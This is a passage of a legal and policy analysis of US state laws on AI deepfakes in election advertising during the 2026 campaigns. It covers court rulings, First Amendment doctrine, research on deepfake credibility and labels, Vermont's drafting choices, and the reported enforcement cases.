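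The order protects only Bartel and Accountability in State Government. Lutey reports that it stops the commissioner and the attorney general from policing the pair's AI-generated advertisements, including those planned for legislative races in the general election. It does not suspend SB 25 for other committees, even those that wanted to send the same mailer. It also does not directly bind candidates, who were not defendants and can sue on their own under SB 25.

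Watters could still uphold SB 25 in a final ruling, though her reasoning makes that unlikely. Montana had 30 days to appeal, but no appeal or later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

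## Could a narrower law survive?

A narrower law could probably survive, but the laws with the best chance would add little to existing law. By early December 2026, no federal court appears to have upheld an election deepfake law against a First Amendment challenge, so drafters have to work from what judges criticised, what they suggested instead, and older rulings on campaign disclosures. Two kinds of statute look defensible: a ban on lies about how to vote, and a ban on knowingly deceptive fakes released just before an election. Mandatory labels are harder to defend than their popularity suggests.

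### What each change would gain

A legislature could start by requiring actual deception or harm. Judge Park faulted Hawaii for punishing a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and Judge Mendez made a similar objection to California's "reasonably likely" test. If a law required proof that voters believed the video, it would look more like a fraud law. But a judge could then act only after the damage was done, and the candidate would have to find voters who had been fooled. A workable compromise is to require that the video give a false account of events that a reasonable viewer would believe, without requiring proof that it changed any votes.

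Requiring knowledge that the content is fake, rather than recklessness, protects a supporter who forwards a fake without checking it. Requiring intent to deceive does more to protect satirists. Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend requiring both, and point to Texas's ban, which remains in force. They acknowledge that the ban has not faced a challenge like the one in California, and that a Texas appeals court struck down a broader neighbouring provision as overbroad.

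A law needs a parody exemption, but the exemption alone is not enough, as Montana found. If the statute does not define parody, the speaker still depends on an official's judgment of what counts. The exemption works better alongside a requirement of intent to deceive, because a satirist whose work is not recognised as parody can still argue that they did not mean to deceive anyone.

Limiting who may sue, as Mendez suggested, would bring the law closer to defamation law. It would also make the law harder to challenge in advance, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) considered "the entire universe of potential complainants" when it assessed the threat to the Babylon Bee. If only one candidate could sue, a satirist would have less to fear but might have to wait to be sued before testing the law.

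A shorter window before an election restricts less speech and covers the days when a rebuttal has the least time to work, so Texas's 30 days are easier to justify than Hawaii's nine months. But many people now vote early, and a fake released 35 days before an election, outside Texas's window, can reach some voters just as they fill in their ballots.

The hardest choice is whether to cover flattering fakes. Covering them restricts more speech, but a court may treat leaving them out as viewpoint discrimination, and Mendez wrote that a viewpoint-based law fails even if it regulates only unprotected speech. He cited *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), in which the Fourth Circuit ruled against a North Carolina law on false "derogatory reports" about candidates. The court objected that, even among false and damaging statements, the law singled out those about candidates. On this reasoning, limiting a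 law to defamatory deepfakes of politicians would not be enough to save it.

A state may be able to avoid North Carolina's problem, because the Supreme Court allows states to single out part of an unprotected category of speech if they do so for the same reason that the whole category is unprotected. A federal ban on threats against the president is valid on this basis, although it does not cover threats against other people. A state could argue that a defamatory fake of a candidate published just before a vote is an especially harmful kind of defamation.

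### Lies about when, where and how to vote

Mendez listed a law against false statements about voting procedures among the alternatives. He cited the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks that lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability but that a narrow ban on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems.

A law limited to deepfakes that mislead voters about voting procedures is still content-based, but it is much easier to tailor. An official can check the date of an election without judging anyone's politics, and a satirist rarely needs to deceive people about it. The harm is concrete, since a voter who turns up on Wednesday for a Tuesday election cannot vote. The Supreme Court has indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about procedures.

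A narrower law would not need to mention AI. As Powers Gardner and Cleland point out, a ban on robocalls that give the wrong election date applies whether the caller used a cloned voice or a hired actor. Legislators also would not have to rewrite such a law whenever the technology changed.

Older laws of this kind have gaps. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland, the defence for the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him. Federal prosecutors have used a Reconstruction-era conspiracy statute, but in 2025 an appeals court overturned a prominent conviction because the government had not proved a conspiracy. A better statute would cover a person acting alone and any vote the state conducts, even one the party has not sanctioned.

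A law's wording also matters because some statements about voting are open to dispute. Lawyers may disagree about who is entitled to vote in an election, even when its date is not in question. The Eighth Circuit's August 2026 order for the Minnesota Voters Alliance shows that an election misinformation law is not automatically safe from a First Amendment challenge.

The main limitation of these laws is how little they cover. They would not apply to the fake bribery confession or to fabricated evidence of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland report that, according to Los Angeles County's registrar, people used AI during California's June 2026 primary to manipulate public footage of ballot counting and support fraud claims.

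### "Paid for by" and "made with AI"

States that prefer labels usually compare them to the notices that say who paid for an advertisement. The Supreme Court upheld such notices in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative group, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to promote it with 10- and 30-second television ads. Federal law required the ads to state who was responsible for them and show this on screen for at least four seconds. The group objected that the notice took up too much of its airtime.

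Eight of the nine justices rejected that objection under exacting scrutiny, the more lenient test that California and Hawaii later asked for. They reasoned that voters can judge a message better if they know who is behind it, and that the notice did not stop anyone from speaking.

Fifteen years earlier, the Court had protected an anonymous speaker. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down the requirement because an author's choice to omit her name is part of her control over what she says. Ohio said the rule helped prevent fraud, but it also applied to truthful leaflets, and the state had a separate law against false campaign statements. The Sixth Circuit struck down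 that kind of law in 2016.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned notices about a speaker's services. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence, even in their advertisements. The Court ruled against both requirements. It said that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages, and that California had not shown that unlicensed centres' failure to disclose their status caused a real problem.

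A short "made with AI" label on paid advertisements resembles the notice in *Citizens United* in that it is brief, could apply to every sponsor regardless of message, and would not expose an anonymous leafleter. A committee that already prints "paid for by" could add three words without losing much space. But "paid for by" identifies the speaker, whereas an AI label is closer to *NIFLA* in that it describes the message and may give viewers a reason to distrust it.

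The label would therefore probably face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents Mendez followed when he applied that test to California's satire label. He also cited *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised had reached charities, even though that figure was factual and relevant. Judges elsewhere have more room to apply *Citizens United*, since neither *NIFLA* nor *Riley* concerned election advertising.

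A state would also have to decide which advertisements need the label. If the law covers every use of AI, a committee must label a truthful advertisement even when software only cleaned up the sound. Covering only deceptive uses would tailor the label better, but somebody would have to decide what is deceptive. California's AB 2355 falls between the two, requiring committees to label advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered. It was not at issue in Mendez's rulings.

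Powers Gardner and Cleland favour disclosure rules that treat human and machine-made advertisements alike, and write that courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure than to bans. That is true of notices about who paid for an advertisement, but deepfake disclaimer requirements have so far lost in court in both Hawaii and Montana.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can help a state meet its burden of proof by testing whether people believe deepfakes and whether a warning helps, but they cannot show whether a fake has changed an election.

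Lucas, the plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii, had examined the first question with Barari and Munger. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025) reports their experiments with about 5,700 Americans. In a simulated news feed, some participants saw a deepfake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got the same story as audio or text. More than 40% of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing.

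The study's main weakness is age, because the researchers collected their data in 2020, when convincing deepfakes were much harder to make.

Other early studies also found limited effects. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. Only about one in six were deceived, but around a third were unsure what to believe, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. In a study of 278 Dutch participants by Dobber and colleagues (2021), those who saw a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician thought less of him, but not of his party.

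A newer study tested almost exactly the kind of video the activist made. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but the confession still influenced many people who believed the warning.

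The finding supports the claim by California's expert that deepfakes are "sticky" and helps a state argue that fact-checks and labels cannot fully replace a ban. It is less helpful to a state defending a disclaimer requirement, because it suggests that much of the harm would remain despite the label. The samples were small, and the person confessing was not a candidate whom participants already liked or disliked.

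Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a headline as less accurate if it carried an "AI-generated" label, whether or not the headline was true and whether a person or a machine had written it. A "false" label lowered the ratings about three times as much.

Disclaimers may also hurt the sponsors of advertisements. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people advertisements for fictional candidates, some with the AI disclaimers that states require. The disclaimers made viewers think worse of the candidate who made the advertisement, even when AI was used harmlessly. In attack advertisements, they hurt the attacker more than they protected the target.

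That makes an AI label seem less like a neutral notice of who paid for an ad. A sponsor who uses AI to illustrate a true claim would have to print a label that reduces her support and makes the claim less believable. States could reply that voters are entitled to hold AI use against a candidate, but the First Amendment problem is that the state forces the candidate to raise the subject.

None of these experiments comes close to the proof Mendez demanded. A state could commission a better one using current tools. Voters would see the same lie as a video and as text, with and without a quick denial from the candidate. If the denial worked against the text but not the video, the state would have evidence for treating deepfakes differently.

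### How Vermont rewrote its bill

Vermont's legislators knew about the California ruling when they worked on their bill, S.23. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025) shows how the text changed. The House narrowed the Senate's version in spring 2025, too late in the session for the Senate to respond, so the two chambers settled their differences the following winter.

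| Element | As introduced, January 2025 | House version, 2025 | Enacted, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person depicted | A candidate on the ballot | A candidate | A candidate, or anyone if the fake gives voters false information |
| Harm | Intent to injure a reputation, influence the result or deceive a voter | Injury to a candidate's reputation, or an attempt to "unduly influence" the result | Injury to a candidate's reputation, or an attempt to unduly influence the result with "materially false information" |
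| State of mind | Knew or should have known | Knew | Knew |
| Size of label | Readable, and at least as large as any other text | Readable | Readable, including by people with disabilities as far as possible |
| Satire and parody | Exempt, with no label | Exempt, with no label | Exempt, with no label |

The Vermont legislature's lawyer, Rik Sehgal, explained Mendez's opinion to senators at a hearing on 16 January 2026, including the narrower alternatives Mendez had listed. He advised that the House version, which covered only deepfakes of candidates, was easier to defend than a Senate proposal to cover deepfakes of anyone. He also reminded them that the opinion was one district judge's decision. Some senators thought the legislature was worrying too much, since about 25 other states had similar laws and a deepfake of Bernie Sanders could mislead Vermonters even when he was not on the ballot.

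A committee from both chambers met on 3 and 4 February, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *S.23 (Act 75)* (2026). Representative Chea Waters Evans wanted to limit the bill to candidates because of the risk to free speech. Senator Brian Collamore replied with the example of a fake Taylor Swift attacking a local bond measure and giving the wrong date for the vote. Sehgal's compromise applied the narrower rule to reputational harm and the wider one to false information for voters, which brought part of the bill closer to the voting-procedure law that Mendez had suggested.

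The committee liked New Hampshire's label, which says the fake was made with artificial intelligence, but Sehgal pointed out that some people would have used ordinary editing software. Vermont's label therefore refers to "digital technology", so those people do not have to make a false statement, as they might under Montana's law.

The governor signed the bill on 5 March 2026, and it took effect at once. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026) allows fines of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for a repeat violation, with higher limits if the violator intended violence. A candidate whom the fake misrepresents can seek a court order but not damages, and state prosecutors can also enforce the law.

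Vermont avoided several of California's mistakes, including the oversized label, compulsory labels for satire and lawsuits by any viewer, but its law has other problems. It applies for 90 days before any election, so with a primary in August and a general election in November, it applied continuously from mid-May 2026 to election day. The reputation rule still covers only damaging fakes. The law does not define "unduly influence", and at the January hearing Sehgal and the senators could not agree on whether a fake endorsement would count as materially false information.

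A more basic flaw in the final definition is that its reputation rule does not expressly require the image to show something false. The rule covers a realistic image that someone "created or intentionally manipulated" by digital means and that injures a candidate. Read literally, it could apply to a genuine, embarrassing photograph that a campaign had brightened, and the campaign would then have to state that the image "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". A judge would probably avoid that result by relying on the words "deceptive and fraudulent" in the term being defined. The original bill had dealt with the problem by requiring a false or fundamentally different impression of events.

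### A draft clause

Combining the safest features produces something like this:

> In the 14 days before an election, no person may publish a realistic image or recording, digitally made or altered, that gives a materially false account of what a candidate has said or done, if the person knows that the account is false and intends viewers to believe it. This section does not apply to satire, parody or news reporting, or to material that carries a clear statement, in any wording, that it is not genuine. Only a candidate in the same election may sue, and only for an order to stop publication. The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

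The clause covers the fake confession if the activist posts it on 2 November, but not if she posts it on 13 October, three weeks before the vote. It also covers the flattering video of a candidate pulling a child out of a river, and lets the candidate's opponent sue over it. It does not cover the parody in which the candidate auctions her votes, or the Talarico advertisement, in which a simulated candidate speaks words that the real one had written. It also does not apply to a supporter who forwards the confession because he thinks it is real, or to a committee that describes its picture as fake in its own words.

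A challenger could still object that the clause singles out candidates, and that it punishes a video but not a text message containing the same lie. The more serious objection is about time, because the clause mainly adds a quick court order to defamation law. Courts are very reluctant to stop someone from speaking before a full hearing has established that the speech is unprotected. If the judge takes several days to hold that hearing, the candidate has the same time to deny the video. If the activist posts it at 9 p.m. the night before the election, there isn't enough time for a hearing or an effective denial.

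The state's best reply is that a denial works less well than removal, because people who know a confession is fake may still hold it against the candidate. But a court order to remove the video helps only with voters who have not yet seen it, and only if other accounts have not already copied it.

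## What could states enforce during the 2026 campaigns?

Most states with election deepfake laws could enforce them up to election day. Judge Park's order stopped Hawaii's main enforcement officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. The final order on California's AB 2839 and the Montana order protected only the people who had sued, and no court had blocked Minnesota's ban. Still, states seem to have made little use of these laws. Candidates and parties filed complaints in several states, but none of those that made the news had led to a reported fine or prosecution by early December 2026.

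### Opinions, injunctions and private suits

A law that a federal judge finds unconstitutional stays on the statute book unless the legislature repeals it. The judge explains in an opinion what is wrong with the law and issues an injunction ordering particular people not to enforce it.

Other trial judges do not have to follow the opinion. A federal judge in Los Angeles or a state judge in Sacramento could disagree with Mendez about AB 2839. Neither the Eighth nor the Ninth Circuit has decided whether an election deepfake law violates the First Amendment, partly because California and Hawaii seem not to have appealed their First Amendment losses. An appeal might have saved their laws, but a defeat would have set a precedent for all nine states in the Ninth Circuit.

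An injunction binds the defendants, their staff and others who knowingly act with them. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court limited whom an injunction can protect. President Trump had ordered limits on birthright citizenship, and three district judges had blocked the order nationwide, not just for the people and states that had sued. The Court held, 6–3, that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal judges. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief but may not extend the injunction further simply because the policy looks unlawful. The Court based this limit on the general powers of federal courts, so it also affects injunctions against state laws.

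Because of *CASA*, Watters protected only the Montana plaintiffs. *CASA* may also explain why Mendez's final order on AB 2839, issued two months later, is narrower than his 2024 order. Park ruled seven months after *CASA* but did not limit her order. Hawaii could have asked the Ninth Circuit to narrow it but did not appeal. A defendant must obey an injunction, even one that is too broad, until a court changes it.

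Speakers can still seek wider protection through a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, such as all the Montana committees that want to send AI-edited mailers. A satirist might also argue that complete relief must cover people who share his videos, since an injunction is less useful to him if his audience is afraid to repost them. He would need evidence of that fear, which Kohls failed to provide in Minnesota.

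Injunctions against officials also generally do not stop private suits, including those by candidates in California, Hawaii and Montana. Texas used this gap in a 2021 abortion law that only private people could enforce. The Supreme Court held that clinics could not get an injunction against the state judges and clerks who would handle those suits. Speakers sued by a candidate under a deepfake law can still raise the First Amendment as a defence, as the New York Times did in *Sullivan*.

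Officials may decline to enforce these laws even where an injunction does not bind them. A prosecutor who enforced Act 191 or SB 25 against a new speaker would probably face another federal lawsuit, and a state that loses such a case can owe the other side's legal fees, as happened in Hawaii.

### The same ad in five states

Suppose the activist runs a small political committee. On 13 October 2026 she pays to promote the fake bribery confession on social media without labeling it as AI-generated. She has never been a plaintiff in a case about a deepfake law.

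Nobody appears to have sued to block Colorado's deepfake law. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) requires disclosure on deepfakes of candidates and lets the candidates sue. It applies during the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election, according to Colorado Newsline.

| State | Who could act against the ad | What the courts had decided | Risk to the activist |
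|---|---|---|---|
| California | Under AB 2839: candidates, committees, elections officials or anyone who saw the video. Under an older law: the candidate depicted. Under AB 2355, the label rule for committees: the state | Mendez found AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his order does not protect her. He did not rule on the other two laws | Low under AB 2839, moderate under the others |
| Hawaii | Prosecutors outside Honolulu, candidates and voter organisations | Park found Act 191 unconstitutional and barred the attorney general, the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing it | Low |
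| Minnesota | The attorney general, county and city attorneys, and the candidate | No ruling on the First Amendment | High, with up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for a first offence |
| Montana | The Commissioner of Political Practices, the attorney general, and the candidate or her party | Watters found SB 25 probably unconstitutional but protected only the plaintiffs | Moderate, with a civil penalty if the commissioner upholds a first complaint |
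| Colorado | The secretary of state's office, after a complaint, and the candidate | No federal ruling | Moderate |

The risk ratings are estimates, and they leave out defamation. The candidate could sue for that in any of the five states.

Posting the ad would have carried the most legal risk in Minnesota. The state's ban already applied by 13 October, and a county attorney could have charged the activist while the candidate asked a judge to stop the video. The activist could have argued that the ban violates the First Amendment, but she would have had no ruling on that question to rely on.

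In Montana, the activist was in almost the same legal position as Bartel, but his injunction did not protect her. Watters's reasons for ruling against SB 25 apply to any committee's ads, yet the commissioner could still have investigated the activist's. The activist could have asked for her own injunction. Bartel waited two months for a decision on his request, so with three weeks left she would have needed an emergency order.

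A committee that relied on news reports might have missed this. Lutey's report on the order was headlined "Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law". Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, told Montanans they could soon see more AI in campaign ads. Any committee other than Bartel's that dropped its disclaimers because of such reports took a legal risk.

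In California, AB 2839 is the weakest of the three statutes available to the candidate. She would have to ask a state judge to disagree with Mendez, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. The older law is easier to defend because it allows labelled deepfakes and lets only the depicted candidate sue, though it too singles out speech about candidates. AB 2355 applies because the activist runs a committee. It would not have applied if the activist had posted the video as a private individual.

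Judge Park had already held all of Act 191 invalid, so a prosecutor on Maui could have charged the activist under it only in theory. The candidate might have tried Hawaii's new Act 247 instead, although it exempts political expression.

Colorado officials would have had a fairly simple case, because the video was realistic, had no label and appeared during the 90-day window. They might not have needed to prove that the activist used AI. Under *8 Colo. Code Regs. § 1505-6-25*, once officials find a potential violation, they can presume that generative AI was involved unless the respondent offers substantial evidence of how the item was made.

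If the candidate sued in Colorado, she might also have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. An earlier version of the state's bill required this, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 HB1147 Amended* (2024). The activist made the video and knew it was false, so she could probably have met that standard. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, so the Ninth Circuit precedents that helped Bartel would not bind a federal judge there.

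### Complaints, warning letters and a hearing

Colorado also had the best-documented enforcement case of 2026. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) described it as precedent-setting. State senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, co-sponsored the deepfake law in 2024 as a member of the lower house. On 5 August 2026, the day the 90-day window opened, she complained about a video from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank.

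The institute opposed Proposition NN, a ballot measure that let the state keep more tax revenue, and Kipp had sponsored the bill that put it on the ballot. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson, 2026) describes a 45-second video in which an AI-generated Kipp works as a grocery clerk and refuses to give a customer change, saying the store is keeping it to fund education. Small text reading "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" appears for about three seconds.

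The state's Elections Division took up the complaint in September. It argued that the label was not clear and conspicuous, because Colorado's law requires a disclaimer as large as the video's other captions. Hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed about the label but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody, according to *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) from Focal News, a small local news site.

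As in Montana, the statute does not define either term. The Elections Division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The institute's lawyer, David Lane, replied that no reasonable person would believe the scene. Lane had the better argument, since a senator working at a checkout is obviously a joke about her tax policy, and advocacy can be satire. A realistic bribery confession would be much harder to defend that way. Cowles relied on the statute's exemption, so his decision does not settle whether the rest of the law is constitutional.

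Focal News reported the dismissal on 25 November, sixteen weeks after the complaint and three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN. Kipp cannot refile it. Two other deepfake complaints in Colorado were still pending review.

In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. His AI-generated ads showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas", according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Patrick's campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".

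Goodwin's complaint also had a timing problem. Texas's 30-day ban would normally have started on 4 October, after she complained. She argued that the 30 days should run back from the start of early voting. Her reading makes sense as policy, because a fake released before early voting can mislead the first people to vote. But courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, and "election" does not obviously mean the start of early voting.

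New York had a clearer dispute over a missing label. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second ad showing AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolling through a park and having an unflattering conversation. The ad stated who paid for it but lacked the AI disclosure that a New York law requires, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. No decision appears to have been reported.

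Other candidates sent warning letters through their lawyers. In Wisconsin, Rebecca Cooke's lawyers wrote to her opponent, the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden, about an August post in which an AI-generated Cooke says she wants to exploit corruption and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Van Orden answered with an AI-generated video of a duck in a socialist T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". Jessica Bichler, a state senate candidate in North Carolina, sent a similar letter to her Republican opponent, Michael Lee. Walker notes that North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads, so Bichler would have had to rely on a more general law, such as defamation law.

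*AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) reports that AI-generated ads, including one that showed candidates in a fist fight, were testing the state's new law by July. The three Montana complaints over Bartel's mailers were the only known complaints in the four states with federal cases.

There may well have been other complaints, and even fines. Election boards and local prosecutors handle many disputes that never make the news, particularly in local races, so the lack of reported penalties is only weak evidence that there were none.

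The same caution applies to lawsuits. In 2026, no speaker appears to have filed a federal challenge to an election deepfake law outside California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana. In Colorado, the Independence Institute defended itself before the hearing officer instead of suing in federal court. Weak enforcement can discourage challenges because it makes standing harder to show.

### How campaigns used AI

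The best figures on AI-made campaign ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October it had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, on which campaigns and other groups had spent more than $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). For the 2024 campaigns, it had found less than $50,000 in such spending.

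Spending rose quickly that autumn. In an article published on 6 October, two of the project's directors put the total at about $80 million on almost 170 ads (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. These sums cover what sponsors paid to promote the ads, not what it cost to make them.

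Wesleyan attributed 81% of the videos and 88% of the spending to Republican campaigns or political action committees. Deck put the Republican share of the ads at 90%. Travis Ridout, one of Wesleyan's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for the technology makes their voters more tolerant of such ads.

Gil (2026) reports in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* that only 27% of the 220 videos had a disclaimer. The other 160 or so did not necessarily break the law. Wesleyan counted any video made partly with AI, including those that used it in place of stock footage of a handshake. Many state laws would not cover such a clip because it is not a deepfake of a candidate. Gil also reports that the ads appeared in 34 states, so at least three of those states had no election deepfake law. Other ads ran outside the periods when the laws applied.

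Some ads were also too fanciful for most deepfake laws to cover. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July ad that showed Governor Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as his successor. AB 2839 would probably not have banned this ad even if no judge had blocked the law, because a reasonable person would not think the machine was real.

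A more difficult example came from the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate and the state's attorney general, released an ad in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender. The campaign had fabricated the monologue. Talarico said that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to pass a law banning such deepfakes.

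This ad invents a speech for Talarico, whereas the one that FIRE and TechFreedom discussed showed a simulated Talarico speaking words he had really written. An invented speech gives voters false information about what he believes, so this ad is a better candidate for regulation. The crayon makes the ad look like ridicule, but a viewer could laugh at it and still think the speech was genuine. Walker reports that Paxton's advertising combined Talarico's real statements with inaccurate ones, which makes the invention harder to spot.

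Texas could have applied its ban only if someone published the video in the last 30 days before the election and intended to deceive viewers. A campaign might avoid the 30-day window by posting an ad in September and leaving it online, though a prosecutor could argue that it was still publishing the ad in October. To prove intent, the prosecutor would have to show that Paxton's campaign wanted viewers to believe the speech was real and was not simply mocking Talarico.

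### How much did the rulings weaken enforcement?

The injunctions directly explain only a small part of the weak enforcement. The disputes over Blakeman, Patrick, Paxton and the Independence Institute all arose in states where no federal court had blocked the deepfake law. Even in Montana, the complaints against Bartel failed nearly four weeks before Watters ruled, because the commissioner decided that the mailers were satire.

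The rulings may also have discouraged officials in other states from bringing cases they might lose. Officials had good reason to be cautious after the opinions, and Vermont's legislators narrowed their bill with the California decision in mind. But no official is known to have dropped a 2026 complaint because of the rulings, and several other problems would have limited enforcement anyway.

Franz and Ridout attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws. Nineteen states had no rules on AI in political ads, and in many of the others the rules applied only for part of the campaign. By 22 June, more than three months before the Texas ban began, AI ads from the group Citizens for Sanity had appeared about 1.4 million times on Facebook users' screens, according to PolitiFact's report on the Texas race. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa,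 told PolitiFact that much of the damage would be done by the time the ban began. A longer window would catch more of these ads but would be harder to defend in court.

Complaint procedures were slow even when they worked as intended. Kipp filed on the first possible day but did not get a decision before the election. If someone had complained about the activist's ad on 13 October, and the case had taken as long as Kipp's did, a Colorado hearing officer would have ruled in early February 2027. A late fine might discourage the activist from doing it again, but it would not help the candidate who lost votes. Colorado's law also lets the candidate ask a court for an injunction, which could be quicker.

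Any of these laws can be useless against someone who posts a deepfake anonymously, but anonymity does not explain why most of the ads in Wesleyan's count lacked labels. Researchers could link those ads to parties and committees, and Blakeman's video named its sponsor on screen throughout. Anonymity matters more for unpaid posts, which spending figures don't include.

Some of the most prominent ads concerned federal races, where it is unclear how far state law applies. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". A Senate campaign could argue that only Congress can require it to label an ad. A state could reply that the Act mainly governs how campaigns raise, spend and report money, and that courts have often read this provision narrowly. No court appears to have decided whether the Act overrides state deepfake laws in federal races.

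Colorado's law covers candidates for federal office, but Louisiana's label rule does not. Enforcement is also more complicated on television, because federal law generally forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads. If Talarico had asked a Texas judge to stop Paxton's ad in October, Paxton's lawyers could have disputed the state's power over a Senate race before the judge considered the First Amendment.
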